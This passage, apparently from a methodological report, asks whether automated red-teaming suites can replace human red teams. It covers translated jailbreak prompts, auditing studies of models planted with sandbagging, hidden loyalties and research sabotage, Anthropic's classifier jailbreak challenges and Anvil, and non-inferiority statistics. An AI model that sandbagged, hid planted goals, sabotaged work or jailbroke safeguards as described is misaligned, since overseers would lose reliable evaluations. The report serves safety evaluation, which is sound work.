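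Gaikwad expects the gaps in AI testing to follow a pattern, because teams in a few countries write most benchmarks, and write them in English. To check this, Gaikwad took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, and had software translate them into five languages. The target was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and another small model labelled its replies safe or unsafe. Gaikwad then dropped the 25 copyright requests, because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, which is a lack of ability and not a sign of safety. The unsafe replies to the other 75 were:

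| Language | Standard requests (50) | Contextual requests (25) | Total (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Prompts in the five other languages drew 35 unsafe replies out of 375, or 9.3%, compared with none out of 75 in English. Gaikwad calculates that a difference this large would occur about once in 800 tries if the true rates were equal. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 375 prompts are 75 requests translated into five languages. The English rate could also be as high as 4.9%, the upper end of the 95% interval for 0 out of 75.

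No speaker of the five languages checked the labels. Gaikwad considers the rates a lower bound, because other researchers found that safety filters do worse on prompts properly adapted to African languages than on plain translations. But a labelling model that misreads Yoruba could just as easily have inflated the rates.

The bigger limitation is that the experiment tests only part of the argument. All the harms came from HarmBench's list and only the language changed, so the results suggest that English tests miss failures in other languages, but not that whole types of harm are missing from the list. A script, not a person, attacked the model. It found all 35 unsafe replies in about two hours on an ordinary computer, so a suite can easily cover more languages once somebody thinks of adding them.

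Gaikwad claims that an automated attacker won't look for harms missing from its list, because it can't detect that the list is incomplete. This is plausible, but one small study of one small model doesn't establish it. Gaikwad says the claim would fail if an automated attacker with an English-centred list found harms specific to non-Western settings as often as evaluators from those settings do. Testing that would require human evaluators, and this study had none.

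Human testers can have the same gap. If everyone in the invented campaign worked in English, the suite's 70% recall applies only to failures in English. Organisers should therefore publish the languages, countries and uses that a campaign covered. They can also reserve some of the testers' time for harms that aren't on the list. For that work, they can hire people who know places where the model will be used but the developer has no staff. Gaikwad recommends measuring the discovery of new types of harm separately from how well an attacker searches a known list.

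### Planting faults

Organisers can learn what both sides missed if they know in advance what there was to find:

1. Someone outside both teams makes copies of the model and gives some of them a known fault, either by training or by changing the configuration, for example by switching off a filter for one language.
2. That person checks that each fault really occurs, and leaves the other copies sound.
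3. The testers and the suite examine all the copies without knowing which are faulty.
4. The organisers count the faults that each side found, the faults that neither found, and the sound copies that either side wrongly reported as faulty.

Suppose the organisers of the invented campaign plant 12 faults. The testers find seven and the suite finds five, including three that the testers also found. Together they find nine and miss three, or 25%. With only 12 faults, the 95% interval runs from 9% to 53%, but recall would give no estimate of these misses.

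The check in step 2 is easy to skip, but it matters because a planted fault sometimes fails to take hold. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models with supposedly planted behaviours. A model passed if it showed the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, it may be because the planted behaviour is weak or absent.

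### What auditors found

Most studies of this kind come from alignment auditing, in which auditors look for hidden or unintended tendencies in a model rather than jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an automated agent that searched for ten planted behaviours. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues asked a human team to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

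*AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), has the largest set of faulty models. It covers 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country's interests, each planted in four ways. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used sabotage of Anthropic's own work as the planted fault.

| Study | Models | Who searched | Result |
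|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ten planted behaviours | Automated agent | Found 7 of 10 |
| Taylor and colleagues | 2 faulty, 3 sound | Human team | Classified 1 of 5 correctly, then 2 of 5 with more methods |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 faulty | Automated agent | Succeeded in 35.5% of runs, or 58.0% with the best added tool |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 faulty, 2 sound | Automated agent, alone and with a human | Alone, exposed 1 of 3; with a human, classified all 5 correctly |

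None of these studies had people and software search the same models separately. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, but with 33 faults planted in records of research instead of in models. Human auditors with AI assistance fully identified 17% of the faults on average. The best model fully identified 32%, though the difference could be due to chance. There were 16 faults that no human identified even partially, and one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fully identified two of them.

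The agent in the study by Treutlein and colleagues had recorded the sabotage in all three faulty models, almost always mentioning it in its notes on individual conversations. But for two of the models, the overall report and average scores covered thousands of other conversations, and the evidence was lost among them. The human auditor, who had two hours, found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The averages were less informative because the sound models in this test behaved worse than Anthropic's released models. In a comparison with a released model, the agent's scores alone would have exposed all three faulty models. Still, a suite can produce a failure, score it correctly and then lose it in a summary, so organisers should match the human findings against the suite's individual flags, not its final report.

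Sound copies are necessary because an auditor can find every fault by reporting everything as faulty. In the first phase of the game run by Taylor and colleagues, the team caught one of the two underperforming models but also wrongly flagged all three sound ones. Without the sound models, the result would have looked like a 50% success rate.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had a similar problem with models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. GPT-6 Astra audited 24 flawed models three times each and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Across these models and eight sound ones, it also made 1,089 reports that a program could check, and 60% failed a check the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, while 15% of the 1,089 described something that wasn't in the model.

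The number of faults found also depends on the rule for counting them. Sheshadri and colleagues allowed their agent ten guesses per run and counted the run as a success if any guess was right. In practice, somebody would have to follow up all ten. *Distill to Detect* (2026) describes a stricter rule. If a model has been trained to prefer a particular soft drink, the auditor has to name the drink, and a report that the model "seems biased" counts as a miss.

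### How realistic planted faults are

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, as they were in software. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model, whereas natural faults may be more spread out. But Taylor and colleagues warn that a fault deliberately trained into a model may be harder to detect than an accidental one.

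The way a fault is planted also affects how often it is found. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours by training models on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then used two different methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviours. Average success across their auditing tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of planting and concealment methods and 22.2% for the hardest. A detection rate therefore depends partly on the skill and methods of whoever planted the faults, and a suite that finds 60% of planted faults will not necessarily find 60% of natural ones.

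Comparing the automated suite and the human red team on the same planted faults is safer, because a fault that is artificially easy to find is often easy for both. The comparison can still mislead if planting leaves traces that one side is better at noticing. For example, the training used to plant a fault might slightly change the model's style, and software that compares thousands of replies could detect a change that a person reading a few dozen would miss.

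For a red-teaming comparison, hidden loyalties and flattery are also the wrong kind of fault, since testers mostly look for ways around safeguards. Organisers could instead weaken the model's refusals for one type of request, or only late in long conversations. A more realistic option is to use an old version of the model with a failure that was discovered only after release, since that fault arose naturally and is known to exist. The testers must not have heard of it, though, which rules out any failure that made the news.

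### Failures that surface after release

Developers learn about failures in released models from bug bounties, users' complaints and their own monitoring. Some of these failures involve no attack. In 2024, during an academic conversation about care for the elderly, a Google chatbot told the user to die. Testers who are trying to get around safeguards could easily miss a failure like that.

To use such cases as a check on both methods, the developer needs to log the following for each one:

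- the version of the model, with its instructions, tools and filters
- the date, the language, and how the developer heard about it
- the strategy, if there was one, and the harm, in the same unit of count as the reference list
- the experts' severity rating, using the same anchors as before
- whether the failure also occurs on the version tested before release

If a failure doesn't occur on the earlier version that both methods tested, neither could have caught it. For each remaining failure, the developer checks whether it was on the campaign's reference list or among the reports that reviewers rejected. To find out whether the suite would have caught it, the developer reruns the suite, exactly as it was before release, on the earlier version and applies the usual matching rule. The campaign can't be rerun in the same way, so nobody can know whether the testers would have found the failure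 with another week.

These counts can make the campaign look worse than it was. Suppose the developer in the invented example fixes all 120 of the testers' findings and releases the model without using the suite's results. Over the next six months, 30 more failures come to light. The campaign caught none of them, because the developer had already fixed everything it caught. If the suite would have caught 12 of the 30, it looks better than the campaign, even though it missed 36 of the 120 failures that the campaign found. The 18 failures that neither method found are more useful, because the developer can look for what they have in common, such as a language or a tool.

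The log also omits unreported failures, which probably differ from reported ones. Someone who has found a way to misuse a model has good reason to keep quiet. A user who receives convincing but dangerous medical advice may never realise it was wrong. Bounty hunters tend to look for failures that earn a reward, and monitoring software finds only the kinds of failure it can recognise. Gaikwad adds that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news and so under-represent harm to people in remote or marginalised communities.

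Suppose the invented model had 100 failures after release, 50 in English and 50 in other languages. Users reported half of the English failures and a tenth of the others, which gives the 30 in the log. If the suite would have caught 24 of the English failures and none of the others, about 12 of its catches would appear in the log. The developer would calculate that the suite catches 40% of post-release failures (12 of 30), when the true figure is 24%.

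Reviewing a random sample of conversations avoids the bias that comes from relying on complaints. However, if a failure occurs in one out of 100,000 conversations, the sample needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including it at least once. People can't read that many, so software has to do most of the reading, and its errors affect the count of failures.

### Searching ordinary requests

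Developers can also look for such failures before release by searching the kinds of requests that ordinary users make. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* that static suites are too small to contain rare failures, while adaptive attackers tend to produce odd, finely tuned prompts that no real user would type. They instead search for categories of request, such as "The query asks about disadvantages of Paris. The query requests a specific number." If many requests in a category lead to bad replies, some user will probably run into the problem, whatever the exact wording.

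The search works as follows:

1. One model, trained on data from 1.4 million public user queries, proposes a category.
2. A second model writes 16 realistic requests that fit it.
3. The target model answers them.
4. A scorer rates how badly each reply breaks a given principle, such as "The assistant should not be sexist", and the average becomes the category's score.
5. The system uses the scores to propose worse categories.

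The researchers tried two versions of the last step. In one, reinforcement learning trains the first model to propose higher-scoring categories. In the other, the system keeps the five worst request-and-reply pairs so far, asks a language model what the requests have in common, and explores variations on the answer. A separate filter can exclude explicit requests for bad behaviour.

They compared both versions with random sampling of categories, which roughly simulates ordinary use, and allowed each method 102,400 requests to the target. Higher scores mean worse replies, but the scale has no fixed meaning, so the scores are useful only for comparing methods. In all 12 combinations of four models and three principles, the worst category found by each version scored higher than the worst found by random sampling. For GPT-4.1-Mini and the principle against supporting illegal behaviour, the two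 versions' highest scores were 2.40 and 2.13, compared with −1.63 for random sampling. Reinforcement learning usually reached slightly higher scores, but the other version needed fewer requests to get close.

Rahn and colleagues used the filter to look for surprising failures in innocent requests. Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested serious crimes when asked for business ideas in the unofficial but legal grey market for cars. When users asked in Chinese for a long-range timeline of technology, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Gaikwad tested, often predicted that AI would rule humanity. The combination of topic, language and format mattered, and a tester would be unlikely to think of it.

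These results are scores and examples, not counts of confirmed failures. The scorers were trained on another language model's judgments, and experts might dismiss some of the flagged replies as harmless. Others might be only minor failures, such as a list of sexist joke names for courses.

The Chinese example is some evidence that automation can discover gaps in its own coverage, since nobody told the system to try that language with that topic. But the harm was already on a list of 12 principles, all taken from a document Anthropic had published, so the search widens the range of requests but not the range of harms. The search also depends on public chat data, so it will rarely propose kinds of request that are rare in those data.

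A developer could run such a search on the same fixed version of the model after both the campaign and the suite have finished. Experts would review the worst categories under the campaign's harm policy. Any confirmed failure that matches neither the reference list nor a flag would count as missed by both methods.

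## Deciding whether the suite may replace the campaign

A developer who has all these measurements still has to decide whether to hold the next human campaign. Managers could cite the 81 real failures that only the invented suite found as a reason to cancel it, or the nine severe findings that the suite missed as a reason to keep it. To stop them from picking whichever figure supports the choice they already prefer, the organisers need to set a rule for the decision before anyone sees the results.

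### Non-inferiority testing in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem when an effective drug already exists and giving patients a placebo would be unethical. They compare the new drug with the existing one and try to show that it isn't worse by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, gives the condition as

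C − T < M,

where C is the effect of the existing drug, T is the effect of the new one and M is the margin. Researchers choose M in advance and calculate a 95% confidence interval for C − T. The new drug passes only if the upper end of the interval is below M, so a good average result from a small trial isn't enough.

The guidance distinguishes two margins. M1 is the existing drug's whole benefit over a placebo, estimated from earlier trials. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of that benefit, and is usually smaller than M1. For example, the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase had reduced deaths after heart attacks by about 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. A new drug, reteplase, had to keep at least half of the 2.1 points, so its trial had to rule out an increase in deaths of 1.05 points compared with streptokinase. The trial did so, and reteplase reached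 the market.

A human campaign recovers 100% of its own findings by definition, so the suite's shortfall is 100% minus its recall. With a margin of 10 points, the lower confidence limit for recall has to exceed 90%.

The equivalent of M1 is what the campaign adds to the tests the developer already runs. If the developer's old static suite would have caught 20% of the low and medium findings in the invented campaign, the campaign adds the other 80 percentage points. A new suite that must keep at least half of that contribution can fall short of the campaign by at most 40 points, so its recall must be at least 60%.

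The comparison with medicine is limited because a new drug can turn out better than the old one, whereas a suite can't score above 100% on a list of what people found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a large Swedish trial that avoided this limitation by counting the cancers that doctors diagnosed after screening had missed them. Among about 106,000 women, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 with the standard two radiologists. The ratio was 0.88, and its upper confidence limit of 1.18 was below the 1.20 allowed by the trial's 20% margin. The closest equivalent in red teaming is failures that surface after a model's release, but users report these too unevenly for them to serve as the main standard.

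### Who should set the margin

The suite's builders shouldn't set the margin, because they want the suite to pass. The developer shouldn't set it alone either, because the developer saves the cost of the campaign while other people suffer most of the harm from a missed failure. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) recommends consulting experts or patient representatives. For a language model, that would mean consulting specialists in each type of harm and representatives of its likely victims. Whoever is accountable for the release should then sign off on the margin.

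The margin is easier to judge when expressed as a number of failures. With a margin of 10 points, the signatory accepts that the model may be released with two of every 20 severe failures that human red-teamers would have found. A signatory who is unwilling to accept those two failures needs a smaller margin.

The margin should be tighter for severe harms because a developer often can't undo them. The FDA similarly said in 1995 that a new therapy must be as effective as existing ones if the disease is life-threatening, can cause irreversible damage, or is contagious and seriously endangers others. A failure that helps someone carry out an attack likewise endangers people who never used the model.

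The organisers also shouldn't widen the margin just because they expect the suite to be cheaper or to find new failures. The EMA draft rejects assumed advantages as a reason for a wider margin at the planning stage, though regulators may weigh advantages that the trial has demonstrated. It also strongly discourages changing the margin after the trial. A developer who saw the invented suite's results first could always choose a margin that the suite would meet.

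### Margins based on human disagreement

Researchers who test whether a language model can replace a human rater have tried to derive the margin from how much people disagree. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) measures agreement within two separate groups of human raters and sets the margin at a fraction, such as half, of the difference between the two measurements. This approach applies to the suite's scorer, not its attacker.

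*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces one rating in each human panel with a model's and compares agreement before and after. To pass, the model may by default increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the experts' agreement is 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, their disagreement is 0.30, and the allowed increase is 0.03. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%), and in 95 (47%) when each model used the prompting method that suited it best. The result depended mainly on the task, so a scorer that passes for one type of harm may fail for another.

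This method gives the widest margin where experts agree least. At an agreement of 0.40, the margin doubles to 0.06. A wider margin is reasonable for matters of taste, but a developer should be stricter when experts disagree about a harm that may be severe and is poorly understood. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

An earlier test, proposed in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025), leaves out one human rater at a time and compares how well the model and that rater agree with the rest. The model passes if it does at least as well as half of the raters, after an allowance for the higher cost of human work. The paper suggests a stricter threshold for high-stakes uses. In safety testing, the allowance for cost also needs scrutiny, for the reason the EMA gives.

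The same idea could help set the margin for a whole campaign. If two equally skilled human teams attacked the same model separately and each recovered only 75% of the other's findings, requiring a suite to recover 90% would hold it to a higher standard than the human teams met. But the developer would still have to decide whether missing a quarter of the severe findings is acceptable.

### How many findings the proof needs

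Even a perfect score proves little if the list is short. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. Applied to a suite that recovers all *n* findings, the lower confidence limit for recall is

α^(1/*n*),

where α is 0.05 for one-sided 95% confidence. The reasoning is simple. If the true recall were 90%, the chance of recovering 20 independent findings out of 20 would be 0.9^20, or about 12%, so a perfect score could easily be luck. With 29 findings, the chance drops to 4.7%.

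A suite must therefore recover 29 out of 29 findings to show that its recall exceeds 90%, and 59 out of 59 to show that it exceeds 95%. Recovering 20 out of 20 shows only that recall exceeds about 86%. (The earlier Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 started at 84% because it is two-sided and approximate.) Manufacturers use the same rule for batches of parts, and the trade magazine Quality Digest also gives the figure of 59.

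Each missed finding increases the number required:

| Findings missed | Needed to show recall above 90% | Needed to show recall above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

Drug regulators normally use two-sided 95% intervals, which leave only a 2.5% chance of a false pass. Under that convention, the required numbers rise from 29 and 59 to 36 and 72.

These numbers are minimums, and a good suite will often fail a test that uses them. A suite with a true recall of 95% has only a 23% chance of recovering all 29 findings. The findings also have to be independent, so 29 findings from eight strategies wouldn't be enough.

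A campaign that yields few severe findings therefore can't justify replacing people for severe harms, however well the suite does, so replacement gets harder to justify as models get safer. If the next version of the invented model has only four severe failures for testers to find, a suite that catches all four has been shown only to have a recall above 47%. An empty list, like the one for GPT-6 Astra, provides no evidence about recall.

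Two partial solutions would give the developer more findings. Three campaigns as productive as the one in the invented example would give 60 severe findings, but the builders would have to leave the suite unchanged throughout. Testing an older version of the model with weaker safeguards would also yield more, though a suite that recovers crude failures may miss the subtler ones that remain in a safer model. If neither is practical, the developer should accept that it can't prove the suite adequate. The EMA draft gives the same advice for trials that would have to be impossibly large, and calls it bad practice to pick an arbitrary margin that a smaller trial could meet.

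### When a weak campaign makes the suite look good

In an ordinary drug trial, careless work tends to hide a real benefit, so the drug fails. In a non-inferiority trial, it can make two drugs look alike, and the FDA warns that this can let an inferior drug pass.

If the invented campaign's testers had been less skilled and had missed the nine severe failures that the suite also missed, the reference list would contain only 11 severe findings, and the suite would have recovered all of them. Its recall would rise from 55% to 100% without any change to the suite. The lower limit would be 76%, so the small number of findings would still prevent a pass at 90%, but the suite could pass against a larger campaign with the same weakness.

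Drug researchers look for evidence that a trial could have detected a difference if there was one. Red-teaming organisers can get similar evidence by planting faults. Before the campaign, they decide how many of these the testers must find for the comparison to count. If the testers find fewer, the campaign was too weak to validate the suite.

### The result for the invented campaign

Suppose the organisers had set margins of 10 points for high-severity findings and 40 points for low and medium ones together.

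| Severity | Recovered | Lower limit (one-sided 95%) | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and medium | 73 of 100 | 65% | Above 60% | Pass |
| High | 11 of 20 | 35% | Above 90% | Fail |

The suite can't replace the experts for severe harms, because it missed nine severe failures and rated only six of the 20 findings high. The 81 new failures it found are a good reason to run it, but fixing them doesn't address the severe ones it missed.

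The suite passes only narrowly for low and medium harms. If findings that share a strategy always succeed or fail together, the 100 findings count as at most 26 independent ones, and the lower limit falls to about 57%. The developer can reasonably use the suite to retest each new version for low and medium harms between campaigns, when there is usually no human testing. Permanently cancelling human testing of those harms would require stronger evidence, because nobody would later catch what the suite missed.

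### Degrees of replacement

Breast cancer screening shows that there are options between using only people and using only software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, describes a trial in which one radiologist plus AI detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (interval 1.00 to 1.09). AI alone detected 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). Both were non-inferior to two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that in the Swedish trial, software assigned women at low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and those at high risk to two, which reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

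A developer has four main options.

Full replacement means cancelling the campaign and releasing the model based on the suite's results. The suite has to pass validation for every severity and type of harm, and its scorer has to rate severe failures as severe. Full replacement also requires some evidence from outside the list of known harms, such as results from tests with planted faults.

Deciding separately for each harm type keeps human testers only where the suite falls short. If the suite is reliable for cyber misuse but not for agents that act without permission, the testers can spend all their time on agents. The suite must be validated separately for each type, so replacing testers for three types of severe harm requires at least 87 severe findings, 29 in each. Running three tests also makes it more likely that the suite passes one by luck. If it were just below the standard for all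 three types, the chance of at least one such pass would be up to about 14%.

In automated search with human review, software runs the attacks and experts check the results it flags. The experts remove false alarms and correct severity ratings, but they can't review a failure that the suite never produced. The Swedish trial is a misleading precedent here, because a radiologist still read every woman's images. A red-teaming expert who sees only flagged results has no such chance to notice what the software missed.

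Periodic human campaigns combine well with the other options. The developer runs the suite on every version and holds a campaign every six months, or sooner after a major change. Each campaign also serves as a new held-out test of the suite. A severe failure may go unnoticed until the next campaign, so this approach suits small updates better than a new model with new abilities.

For the invented suite, the best choice is probably to combine the last two options, with experts red-teaming the model for severe harms before every major release.

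### What voids a validation

A non-inferiority trial relies on the assumption that the existing drug still works as well as it did in earlier trials. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, a type of heart drug. Early trials showed that they reduced deaths, but doctors now prescribe other drugs alongside them, so the old estimates may no longer apply. A suite's validation can likewise become outdated, and a developer should repeat it after any of these changes:

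- **A new model family.** It may have different weaknesses, and attacks tuned to the old models may no longer work.
- **New tools or modalities.** If the model can now browse the web or accept images, it can fail in ways that the suite never tests.
- **Changed safeguards.** A new filter may block the suite's attacks but let through the ones people would try.
- **A changed scorer or attacker model.** This changes both what the suite finds and what it counts as a failure.
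- **Training on the suite.** The model may learn to pass the suite's tests while other failures remain.

The suite needs a new check even after an upgrade. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one AI mammogram reader. The upgrade helped with cancers that people were already catching at screening. The newer version gave 93.5% of them its highest risk score, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For cancers that screening had missed, both figures were about 45%.

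The last item on the list is hard to avoid, because developers run a suite to fix what it finds. Suppose the invented developer trains the model until the suite no longer triggers any of the 165 real failures it found. The 36 human findings the suite missed may all remain. If they do, the suite would report no failures and its recall on those 36 would be zero, although its last validation gave 70%. The developer should therefore report the 70% only for the version the organisers tested, and keep some of the suite's attacks out of training.

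### A reporting template

Wei and colleagues report six measures for their automated search: how fast it finds vulnerabilities, how many categories of harm it covers, how severe the results are, how many are false positives, how often a failure recurs in repeated trials, and how much the attacks differ from known ones. None of these is recall against human findings. A report on replacement needs recall as well, along with the conditions of the comparison. For the invented campaign, it could fit on one page:

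| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed use | Retesting low and medium harms between campaigns |
| System | Model version, instructions, tools, filters and test dates |
| Human campaign | Two weeks, in English; number of testers, experience, hours, access and instructions |
| Suite | Version and freeze date; 100,000 attempts in one run; cost |
| Contamination | Who had seen the findings; which strategies the organisers excluded |
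| Unit and matching rule | Same strategy and same harm; two blind reviewers and their rate of agreement |
| Margins | High 10 points, low and medium 40; who set them and when |
| Reference list | 120 findings: 55 low, 45 medium, 20 high |
| Recall | Low 40 of 55, medium 33 of 45, high 11 of 20, with intervals |
| High findings also rated high | 6 of 20 |
| Precision | 55% (48% to 63%), from blind review of 72 of 216 unmatched flags |
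| Severity agreement | Weighted kappa 0.61, with the full table and the experts' agreement with each other |
| Planted faults | 12 planted; testers found 7, suite 5, neither 3 |
| Decision | Pass for low and medium, fail for high |
| Expiry | Next major change to the model, safeguards or suite, or six months |

The developer should also publish the failed tests, because a reader who sees only the row for low and medium harms would get a very different impression of this suite.

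### The case for keeping people

Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) object to making replacement the goal. In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, they argue that automation should make human testers more skilled instead of reducing the need for them. They base much of their case on content moderation, where social media companies introduced software partly to cut costs. They say it remains unclear whether this made moderation more effective, and that moderators had to work faster without more support. Many left, and some sued. The software also wrongly flagged posts on subjects such as LGBTQ+ issues, which could leave moderators with more to review.

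They make two further arguments that apply more directly to testing. The first is that testers need enough control over their work to make real judgments, and a process built around software can take that control away. The second is that methods that scale well rely on standard attacks, whereas some harms depend on local norms and politics. They cite Facebook's failure to detect hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar.

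Evidence from red teaming itself gives this some support. Feffer and colleagues reviewed red-teaming instructions and found that people can use judgment to turn background information into attack strategies, while automated agents need detailed instructions about methods. One red teamer interviewed for *Organization Matters* said that in a new field, with no data or templates, experts have to write the first examples before anyone can build an automated tool.

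The argument for replacing the campaign is that human campaigns are slow and miss a great deal. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) makes the point about speed but favours combining software with human oversight. In a Swedish cancer screening trial, two radiologists working without AI caught 73.8% of cancers, while the group with AI support caught 80.5%. Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* reports that the AI agent ARTEMIS came second overall in a live test on a real network, ahead of 90% of the human participants. Automation can also spare people from reading distressing material, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

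The reply is a convincing argument against relying only on people. In the invented campaign, a developer who relied only on people would have released the model with 81 real failures that the suite had found. But the reply doesn't show that software would catch what people catch, and the nine severe misses are evidence that this suite wouldn't. The argument from content moderation is also weaker than it looks, since it mostly shows that companies treated moderators badly, which they could do with or without automation.

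The strongest practical reason to keep red-teamers is that every new validation requires a skilled human campaign. Zhang and colleagues found in earlier work that moderators build up specialist knowledge over time, and red-teamers presumably do too. A developer that stops employing them may have nobody who can find the severe failures needed to test the next suite.

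## Developers' comparisons on their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both compared automated attacks with human red-teamers on their own models. In the comparisons they published in 2026, the automated attacks far outperformed the human red-teamers, but the companies mostly measured yield. Only one of these comparisons includes enough detail to make a rough estimate of recall across attack strategies, which is about 62%.

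### Constitutional Classifiers

In early 2025 Anthropic published tests of Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company wrote plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content, used language models to generate examples from them, and trained the filters on those examples. It was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that work on most forbidden questions.

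Human testers attacked the system first. About 182 people took part over two months, according to the trade publication MediaPost, and Anthropic offered them rewards of up to $15,000. Leike, Kaplan, Perez and other Anthropic researchers (2025) estimated the total effort at over 3,000 hours. Nobody got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the red-teamers attacked a prototype that refused too many requests and needed a lot of extra computation. The company then built an updated version that raised refusals by only 0.38% and tested it with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. These prompts succeeded 86% of the time against a model without classifiers and 4.4% of the time against the updated system.

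The 3,000-hour human campaign and the 10,000-prompt automated test covered different systems, so their results can't be used to calculate recall, the share of human findings that the automated test also finds. The human campaign also found no universal jailbreak, so there was none for the automated test to recover.

The 4.4% figure is weak evidence about universal jailbreaks, because it could mean either that every strategy works occasionally or that a few work every time. The second case is much more dangerous, since anyone who finds one of those few strategies can reuse it for many questions.

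Anthropic next invited the public to attack a guarded demo of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3 to 10 February 2025. HackerOne, the bug bounty company that helped run the challenge, reports in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that 339 people took part and held over 300,000 chats with the model. Four teams earned a total of $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks.

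Based on synthetic tests, Anthropic had described the updated classifiers as about as robust as the prototype, yet people broke them within about a week in the public challenge. The prototype may have held out partly because it refused so much. The public challenge also had more participants and different rules, and those participants might have broken the prototype too. Only running the same challenge on the prototype could have settled this. Anthropic could still learn about its automated test by checking whether the 10,000 prompts included any of the winning teams' strategies.

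In a later post on its next generation of classifiers, Anthropic traced part of the original system's weakness to checking inputs and outputs separately, which missed jailbreaks that linked the two. A new classifier that reads both together cut human red-teamers' successful attempts by more than half.

### Carrying human results over to a new version

Anthropic again had to deal with differences between versions in its May 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The report combined results from human testers on earlier versions of the safeguards with automated tests of the released version. According to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), ASL-3 protections now apply to models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons.

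In such a combination, people attack an early version of the model and find few problems. The developer then runs the same automated test on the early version and the release version. If the release version scores at least as well, the developer infers that it would also have held up against human attackers.

Judging a new version of a filter by automated scores only works if those scores predict how well people will do against it. It may block everything in the automated test and still have a weakness that the test doesn't cover. Medical researchers take a similar risk when they judge a heart drug by its effect on blood pressure instead of counting heart attacks. In the public challenge, people broke a system that had done well in synthetic tests, which is a reason for caution.

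A developer can test the assumption by collecting human and automated results on several versions of its model and checking whether the two sets of results rank the versions in the same order. Three versions aren't enough, because two unrelated rankings of three items agree one time in six. With five versions, they would agree by chance one time in 120.

Anthropic will probably need to infer robustness from automated scores again. It promises in its roadmap that future safeguards will be "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", and it can't run a months-long human campaign on every update. The inference is safest after a small change to a filter that people have recently attacked.

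### Anvil and the bug bounties

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an automated method that could find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. According to *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of its roadmap, the company decided in advance to judge this by whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty's.

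Choosing the test before seeing the results was good practice. But the criterion, "more substantial in aggregate", leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and Anthropic itself judged whether it was met. The test also measures yield (how much was found) rather than recall (what share of the existing problems was found).

The company declared the goal met in October and published details of the system, Anvil, on 13 November. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 summarised them in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). Anvil attacks a model and its classifiers by running many separate Claude sessions in parallel. Researchers can suggest starting strategies, and each session then adapts its approach to the target's replies.

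Anthropic compared Anvil with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison used the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, giving 24 question-classifier pairs. Anvil's best jailbreak was more severe than the best human submission in 23 pairs and equally severe in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months. 智东西 adds that Anvil's jailbreaks were more severe on average for the same number of requests.

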